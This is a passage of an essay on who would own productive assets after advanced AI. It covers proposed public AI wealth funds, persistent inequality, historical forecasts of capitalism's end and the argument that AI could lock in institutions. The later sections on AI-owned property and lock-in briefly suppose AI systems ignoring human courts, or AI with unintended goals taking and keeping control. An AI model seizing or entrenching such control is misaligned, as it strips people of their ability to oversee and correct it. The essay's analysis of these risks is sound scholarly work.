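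Suppose every member receives 100 from the group's earnings and another 50 in housing and services from its property. A skilled engineer who could earn 140 in a city will stay, because staying is worth 150. If debt reduces the 50 to 20, staying is worth only 120 and the engineer leaves. Average earnings then fall, which gives the next most skilled member more reason to leave.

This problem would largely disappear if nobody could earn a good wage elsewhere. But people with a lot of capital could still move it to a country that shared less. A public fund that already owned shares in their companies would be less exposed to such moves than a government that relied on taxing them. The kibbutzim are also a limited guide because they were small, voluntary communities, mostly founded by people who believed strongly in equality. They show that equal sharing can last for generations under favourable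 conditions, including wealth.

### Public stakes in AI, proposed and enacted

Governments have so far done much less than politicians and companies have proposed. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, and KPMG (2025) expected that creating it would be neither quick nor cheap. That August the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June 2026 that the White House would support owning stock in AI companies too, according to Fortune (2026). Income from the government's shares has no set purpose, so none of it is reserved for people who lose their jobs.

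The United States has also enacted a very small version of universal basic capital. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7 per cent annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, far too little to live on.

The most ambitious American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. The bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that harmed the public. Companies with other businesses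 would have to separate them from their AI business. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5 per cent dividend would pay each American more than $1,000 a year.

That payment looks optimistic for now. The fund would own half the stock, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to become profitable. The commission would also have mixed motives, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but doing so could reduce everyone's dividend.

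OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The company calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". By July it was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values the stake at about $42.6 billion and finds no sign that other AI companies have agreed to do the same. The stake is worth about $125 per American, so a 5 per cent return would pay each of them about $6 a year. It would also be far too small to control the company.

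OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now favours "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). People would not own the data centres under this scheme. An allowance they could sell would work much like an income that varied with the price of computing, while one they could not sell would be closer to a free service.

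Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it would let more people have capital accounts and let the accounts hold more than index funds, the only investments they can hold now. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would consider a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and other ways to share equity only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. In an essay of the same name, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Waiting for mass unemployment would avoid large changes that might prove unnecessary, but by then workers would have lost much of their bargaining power, and shares in successful AI companies would probably cost far more.

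In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the returns.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their civic as well as financial benefits. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies are very different from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. A technology company can move abroad, which an oilfield cannot, and is more likely to become worthless because of a rival's invention. These differences are a good reason for a fund to buy shares in many industries, but a weaker reason not to have a fund.

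None of these proposals would change the economic system today, because private owners would keep most of the country's productive assets. Sanders's bill could change it later if AI companies came to own most of those assets and the fund kept its half of the companies, although a stake of exactly half would be a borderline case.

### Whether today's owners would stay on top

If governments did little, existing fortunes might become permanent. Rudolf Laine, a co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, argued this in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), published under the name L Rudolf L. He points out that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Investors therefore have to share their gains with the unusual people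 who can build such companies. If anyone with money could run copies of the best AI engineer or entrepreneur, investors would no longer need those people, and newcomers without capital would have no way to overtake those who already had it.

Laine also doubts that governments would equalise wealth, because past large reductions in inequality followed wars, revolutions, epidemics or the collapse of states. Without redistribution, relative wealth would stay fixed if everyone earned the same return on their savings. Someone with $1 million and someone with $10,000 could both become a hundred times richer, and the first would still have a hundred times as much as the second.

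The writer Scott Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Some are speculative, such as people moving to other stars or into virtual worlds, while others are more ordinary. A rich person with four children might leave each a quarter of the fortune, though Alexander expects some of the rich to keep theirs intact. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene, and thinks voters who oppose wealth taxes today might support them once capitalists were no longer needed for growth. He writes that everyone would eventually become equal if taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate.

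A wealth tax shared equally among citizens could take a long time to even out fortunes. Suppose all assets return 10 per cent a year, everyone reinvests everything, and the government takes 2 per cent of all wealth each year and shares it equally. Total wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, but an existing fortune grows by only about 8 per cent. A person who starts with 1,000 times the average wealth would still have about 400 times the average after 50 years and 160 times after a century. Raising the rate, either for everyone or only for larger fortunes, would narrow the gap faster. The result also depends on who receives the money. If the government spent it on an army of robots, the tax would not make citizens more equal.

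Industrialisation is the best historical evidence that owners can lose their position peacefully. When it began, Britain's landed aristocrats were very wealthy and dominated parliament. Thomas Piketty estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) that farmland made up more than half of British national wealth in 1700 but less than a tenth by 1910. Land was still useful, but most new wealth came from factories, railways and trade, and much of it went to people who had started with little. Aristocrats who owned coalfields or land in central London stayed rich, mostly because they happened to own what the new economy needed.

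Even small gains by newcomers add up. If existing owners keep 99 per cent of all wealth in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. If existing owners keep 80 per cent each time, this takes about three rounds.

This comparison offers limited reassurance, because industrialists overtook landowners partly through skills and ideas that landowners lacked, and Laine expects AI to remove that advantage. Investors today can also buy shares in the whole stock market, which would have protected an eighteenth-century landowner from depending entirely on farming. But some companies aren't publicly traded. Trammell and Patel observe that an ordinary American retirement account can't invest directly in the AI company xAI, while the sultan of Oman can. If the best investments stayed private, large fortunes would grow faster than small savings,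 and inequality would increase instead of staying the same.

The aristocrats' decline also offers little reassurance to people who own nothing, because new owners replaced the old ones and ordinary people gained mainly through wages and votes. In a later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander treats lasting rule by a few rich owners as a small possibility, on a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and abundance for everyone. He gives no estimate to support this, and abundance would not settle who controlled the machines.

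### If AI systems owned property

Laine and Alexander mostly assume that people, or the governments they elect, would still own the machines. AI systems cannot currently own property in their own name, but companies can, and an AI system could run one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might already allow a company with no human members to follow the instructions of software. Other lawyers dispute this, and no court has settled the question.

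AI systems that own assets could gain on human owners by spending less. In an interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the case of people or AIs that value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Suppose assets return 10 per cent a year. AI systems begin with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything, while people begin with 99 per cent and spend half their returns. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 99 years. People would be about 125 times as rich as when they started, but their control over the economy would have shrunk every year. AI systems that earned higher returns than people would catch up sooner.

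*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that neither property nor shares in AI companies would protect any human, even a billionaire, from a permanent loss of position. This is plausible if AI systems could ignore human courts, since shares have value only if someone enforces the owner's rights. But AI systems that traded with each other might also want reliable property rights, and might respect human claims to avoid weakening their own. Governments could also forbid ownership by AI systems while they still had the power to enforce the ban, though they would face pressure to relax it if AI-controlled companies were more productive than others.

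An economy of AI owners could be more fully capitalist than one in which humans own all the machines. An AI system that could refuse a job, bargain over its pay and spend what it earned would be a worker in the usual economic sense. The economy would then have private ownership, market prices and wage labour, although few of the owners or workers would be human. If AI owners used other software only as equipment, there would be no wage labour, and people would disagree about whether the economy was capitalist, as they do about an economy of human shareholders and robots. If a single AI system owned everything, it would have nobody to trade with, and its economy would be centrally planned.

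## How well people have forecast the end or permanence of capitalism

Forecasts about who will own the machines after advanced AI can't be checked yet, but people have been predicting capitalism's end, or its final victory, for more than 150 years. Boldizzoni (2020), in *Foretelling the End of Capitalism*, surveys two centuries of such predictions and finds that none of those foretelling its end has come true. That record is a reason for caution about new predictions. The reasons each forecast failed also matter, because some of those reasons would no longer apply if machines did the work.

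### Marx on crisis and revolution

Marx expected capitalism to destroy itself. In his account, competition makes firms replace workers with machines, the unemployed hold down everyone's wages, and large firms absorb small ones, until a poor but well-organised working class takes over. The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, quoted in Cooper's *Capitalism's Nine Lives*, allowed for one other outcome, "the common ruin of the contending classes". Marx set no date, but during the financial panic of 1857 he worked through the nights to write down his economic theory before the upheaval he thought was coming.

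Workers in industrial Britain became much richer, not steadily poorer as Marx had predicted, and there was no revolution. The revolutions that abolished private ownership came in largely agricultural countries such as Russia and China. Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), also pointed out that growing misery would not necessarily bring capitalism down, and that if capitalism did fall, the result might be chaos or some system other than socialism. Someone who gave growing misery, the fall of capitalism and the arrival of socialism a 60 per cent chance each, assuming the earlier steps had happened, should give the whole sequence only about 22 per cent.

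In *Always Dying, Yet Never Dead*, an interview with Kaiser-Schatzlein (2020), Boldizzoni says that Marx had too much faith in technological change as a cause of social change. The same criticism applies to anyone who predicts that AI alone will bring new rules of ownership.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold in a century, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by having more than their neighbours. He thought that once people had met their absolute needs, most would turn to other things and come to see the love of money as a kind of illness. He assumed there would be no important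 wars or population growth. There were both, but output still grew about as fast as he expected.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds American output per person on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then barely changed, and was 38.5 hours in 2012. Even if the week had shrunk by the same percentage in the century after 1930 as in the century before, Americans would work about 32 hours in 2030, rather than fifteen.

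Friedman mainly blames inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012, so most families never received the gains that Keynes expected them to spend on leisure. This fits the timing well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the best-paid Americans did receive those gains, and the economists Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that long hours became more common among highly paid men after 1980. Relative needs may have mattered more than Keynes thought, and many jobs became safer and more pleasant.

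Keynes was right about production but wrong about who would benefit and what they would do with the gains. A forecaster today could make the same mistakes about AI. But a forecast of more free time would no longer depend on people choosing to work less, as Keynes's did, if nobody wanted to hire them.

### Decline through success

Schumpeter asked whether capitalism could survive and answered, "No. I do not think it can." He expected its success to undermine it. Large firms would turn innovation into routine work for teams of specialists, leaving entrepreneurs with nothing to do. He compared entrepreneurs to medieval knights, who lost their place when war stopped depending on individual skill. The same firms would replace small proprietors with shareholders, who would not fight for a factory they had never seen. Capitalism would also produce a growing class of educated critics.

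He added that such an analysis shows only what would happen if present tendencies continued and nothing else interfered. He also called a century "a short run", so his forecast has not strictly failed. But for more than 80 years events have mostly gone against it. Innovation did not become routine, new companies led by their founders have repeatedly overtaken established ones, and from the 1980s many governments sold state firms to private owners.

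Advanced AI could finally make innovation routine, if AI systems did the research and started the companies. Even then, capitalism might not end as Schumpeter expected. He thought that automatic progress would eventually reduce business profits to little more than managers' salaries, but owners of scarce land or machines could still earn a return. Shareholders also would not need to fight for their factories if automated police did it for them. Schumpeter's own comparison with the old nobility also allows for another outcome, because he notes that the nobles went on to serve as courtiers, diplomats and politicians. Owners could similarly keep their position after entrepreneurs had gone.

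### Forecasts made during the Cold War

Paul Samuelson wrote one of the best-selling economics textbooks of the twentieth century. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), its 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of American output and projected that it could overtake America's between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, the dates had moved to between 2002 and 2012. Under the 1961 projection, Soviet output had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than American output to catch up by 1984, or about 2 points faster to catch up by 1997.

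Campbell McConnell's rival textbook also put Soviet output at half of America's in 1963, growing two to three times as fast, and still put it at half in 1990. These claims were incompatible, because if the Soviet economy had grown by 6 per cent a year and the American economy by 3 per cent, the Soviet economy would have been about 9 per cent larger than the American one by 1990.

*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) traces the textbooks' optimism about Soviet growth partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient. The textbooks drew a curve showing the most that a country could produce and placed the Soviet Union on it. Since the Soviet Union invested more than America did, this implied that it would grow faster. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, whose textbooks were further to the left, avoided the error by describing Soviet institutions in more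 detail and making more tentative claims. As late as 1989, Samuelson's textbook said that a command economy could "function and even thrive" (quoted in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*). People have therefore misjudged how long the alternatives to capitalism would last, as well as how long capitalism would.

Other economists expected capitalism and communism to become more alike. In 1961 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that the two systems were learning from each other, with communist countries making more use of prices and managers' discretion and Western countries adding public services and planning. He set no date for them to converge. But planning later collapsed in eastern Europe, and Western governments gave up much of their own. The theory depended on communist governments being able to keep adding markets without losing control. The Soviet government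 could not do this, but China's did, and its mixture of markets and state ownership is the best evidence for the theory.

In the summer of 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked in an essay, *The End of History?*, whether liberal democracy was the final form of government. He argued that fascism and communism had failed and that no other ideology had a comparable appeal across the world, while science and the desire for prosperity pushed countries towards markets. Within months, communist governments fell across eastern Europe. His economic forecast has held up fairly well, but his political one has done worse. He had assumed that growing prosperity would bring democracy, but China became rich without becoming democratic. Several democracies have also turned authoritarian since he wrote. Fukuyama later accepted one objection, that history could not end while science kept changing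 what people could do.

### Two open forecasts

Van Bavel applies his theory of the rise and decline of market economies to the present. Utrecht University's *Western market economy has had its time*, which summarises his argument, calls it plausible that the end of the Western market economy is near. It points to growing inequality of wealth, rich donors' influence on elections and the bursting of financial bubbles. The forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, and some of its warning signs are common. Bubbles burst in 1720 and 1929, and market economies recovered. The theory could still be right, since the earlier declines van Bavel describes took a century or more.

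Paul Mason, who thinks information technology undermines prices, has made a forecast for 2060. *Will AI kill capitalism?* (Mason 2026) describes a war game in which five factions compete in Britain: the state, established companies, workers, American AI companies and China. They choose moves over six electoral cycles up to 2060, remembering what failed and who wronged them. Moves range from coexistence to a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 per cent, the state has to ally with either the established companies or the American ones. Mason ran the game tens of thousands of times with varied starting values, and no run produced a stable capitalism by 2060. When the state stayed democratic, it usually sided with British companies and workers against the American firms. In many runs, Britain moved beyond capitalism.

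The number of runs does not measure how likely the result is. Suppose capitalism has a 40 per cent chance of breaking down in each cycle. If it can never recover, it will be intact after six cycles in about 5 per cent of runs. If a broken-down system also has a 40 per cent chance of recovering in each cycle, capitalism will be intact in about 50 per cent of runs. More runs would make either estimate more precise without showing which assumption about recovery is realistic.

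At least one of the game's rules looks too strict. Mason assumes that only corporation tax could fill the treasury if wages collapsed, but Britain also taxes spending and property. Capitalism could also become unstable without being replaced. A useful test would be to start the game in 1979 with that year's factions and see whether it reproduces the next few decades.

In 2015, Mason had already predicted a gradual move beyond capitalism, so the game is not an independent source for the idea. In an earlier essay, *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism* in The New World, he traces the idea to an 1858 notebook in which Marx imagined that pooled knowledge, a "general intellect", would undermine capitalism. Marx dropped the idea in his later work.

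### Whether Marx's mistake is a good guide

Goldstein and Salib argued in August 2026 that markets under democratic government will remain the best system even in the far future. This is a claim about which institutions would work best, so it could be true even if those institutions did not survive. They conclude that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy do not depend on conditions that advanced AI would remove. For example, voters don't have to know the best policy, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote the government out.

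Goldstein and Salib accept that the institutions might need radical changes. If every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest excluding systems that merely carry out their owners' wishes, or limiting AI systems' share of the vote.

Some writers liken people who now predict disaster to Marx, who correctly saw pressure on wages and a growing concentration of wealth and power but did not foresee how societies would respond. Democratic governments built welfare states, and markets created jobs that nobody in his time could have imagined, such as ultrasound technician. Early fortunes also did not decide who would dominate later. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither dominates world markets today.

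The comparison is good evidence that institutions can adapt in ways that prove forecasts based on current trends wrong. It is weaker evidence that people can safely ignore such warnings, because a warning may help cause the adaptation. Boldizzoni told Kaiser-Schatzlein that without such forecasts nobody would have been prompted to reform capitalism. Germany's early welfare state, for instance, was partly an attempt to draw workers away from socialism.

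The main problem with the analogy is that these institutions adapted while employers still needed people. New occupations replaced old ones because people still did some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Governments shared wealth partly because workers could strike or rebel. Advanced AI could remove both reasons. The analogy also leaves out countries where liberal institutions did not survive, such as Germany and Italy between the wars.

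Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, the losers would be a majority of voters and could demand redistribution, and their spending would still guide production. They also argue that the comparison with oil states is misleading, because the original theory concerned governments funded by income from abroad, while a government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the AI's owners to pay. Even if one company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could take it over.

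These replies are persuasive as long as elections decide what the government does, but less so if the company that voters want to take over also runs the systems that the police and army depend on. Needing owners' taxes would make a government responsive to the public only if ownership were already widespread, so redistribution would have to come early. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that cheap, powerful weapons might keep governments afraid of their citizens. That might preserve some of citizens' bargaining power, but it would also give governments a strong reason for mass surveillance.

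Goldstein and Salib also question whether human labour would lose its value. Suppose an AI system earns 100 dollars an hour doing research and could do in six minutes the cleaning that takes a person an hour. Those six minutes of research are worth 10 dollars, so the system's owner would gain by paying a person less than 10 dollars to do the cleaning instead. This is comparative advantage, and it can keep people employed even if machines do everything better. But if owners added so many machines that an hour of machine time was worth only 5 dollars, the owner would pay at most 50 cents for the same cleaning. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could fall in this way if valuable work for AI ran out, or if AI and people competed for the same scarce resources.

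### What a small sample can support

The historical case for expecting change has weaknesses of its own. There are few large shifts in production to learn from, and fewer that happened independently. Even if five independent shifts had all led to new economic institutions, that would not establish a law, because it would happen about once in 20 times if the true chance for each were only 55 per cent.

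The best-known cases are famous partly because institutions changed. Historians have good reason to study the Black Death and the end of serfdom together. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed tens of millions without producing a new economic system, so it rarely appears in such comparisons. Goldstein and Salib list changes that liberal institutions survived, including electrification, nuclear technology and computing. Electricity also spread through the Soviet Union without making it capitalist. The chance that a new technology changes the economic system is therefore lower than the famous cases suggest. But Goldstein and Salib's list is selective too, because it covers changes that liberal institutions survived. A fairer test would first list every large change in production, then check what happened to ownership, coordination and labour.

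Even a complete list would not include an economy that could run without human workers. Someone who had only seen water between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius would have plenty of consistent evidence but no reason to expect ice or steam. The lack of a precedent weakens the argument that capitalism will adapt because it always has, and it equally weakens the argument that a new system must follow because one did before.

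### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

A long record of change could also be a poor guide to the future if AI removed the causes of change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They call a feature of society locked in when its long-run future, once uncertain, has narrowed to far fewer possibilities. They do not claim that lock-in is likely.

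Their argument has three steps:

1. Computers can store goals without error. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1-in-1,000 chance of corruption between checks. If three copies vote, the error wins only when at least two are corrupt, about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it wins about once in 100 million.
2. AI systems can apply the goals faithfully. An institution could restart an unaltered copy of its original AI to judge a new case, like a founding judge who never aged or changed her mind.
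3. A dominant institution can defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers supported it, loyal AI systems could outnumber any opponents and watch for threats.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Under other governments, rulers died and their successors had other ideas, new technologies such as the printing press helped new beliefs spread, and subjects rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government with AI officials and police might face none of these dangers. Ageing may have mattered less than one would expect, though. They cite an estimate suggesting that dictators would rule only about four years longer on average if they did not age.

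Finnveden and colleagues also argue that even a small annual risk should be taken seriously. If society had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, it would have an even chance of doing so within about 700 years. Nobody would have to plan this from the start. Leaders might first want stability for their own lifetimes, because AI could make wars and inventions come much faster, and then find it easy to extend that stability.

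Goldstein and Salib object that the argument assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. In their view, elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such an institution. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to be bound forever when they could sign ordinary contracts and treaties. This is a strong objection to treating lock-in as the default, but it is weaker if one country or company gains a lead that keeps growing, which RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage", because others might then have no say. Finnveden and colleagues also think stability might need less than a world government.

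The second step is the least secure, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, let alone for a million years. But failure would not necessarily restore frequent change, since AI systems with other goals might take control and keep it. An institution could also avoid difficult new cases by stopping research and economic growth. That would be safe only if it had no rivals, because a competitor that kept innovating could overtake it.

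Using AI to make an institution permanent would not necessarily preserve capitalism. AI systems could permanently enforce the property titles of 2040, which would fix who owned what. But if they permanently guaranteed free elections instead, each generation could choose again between private ownership, public funds and planning.
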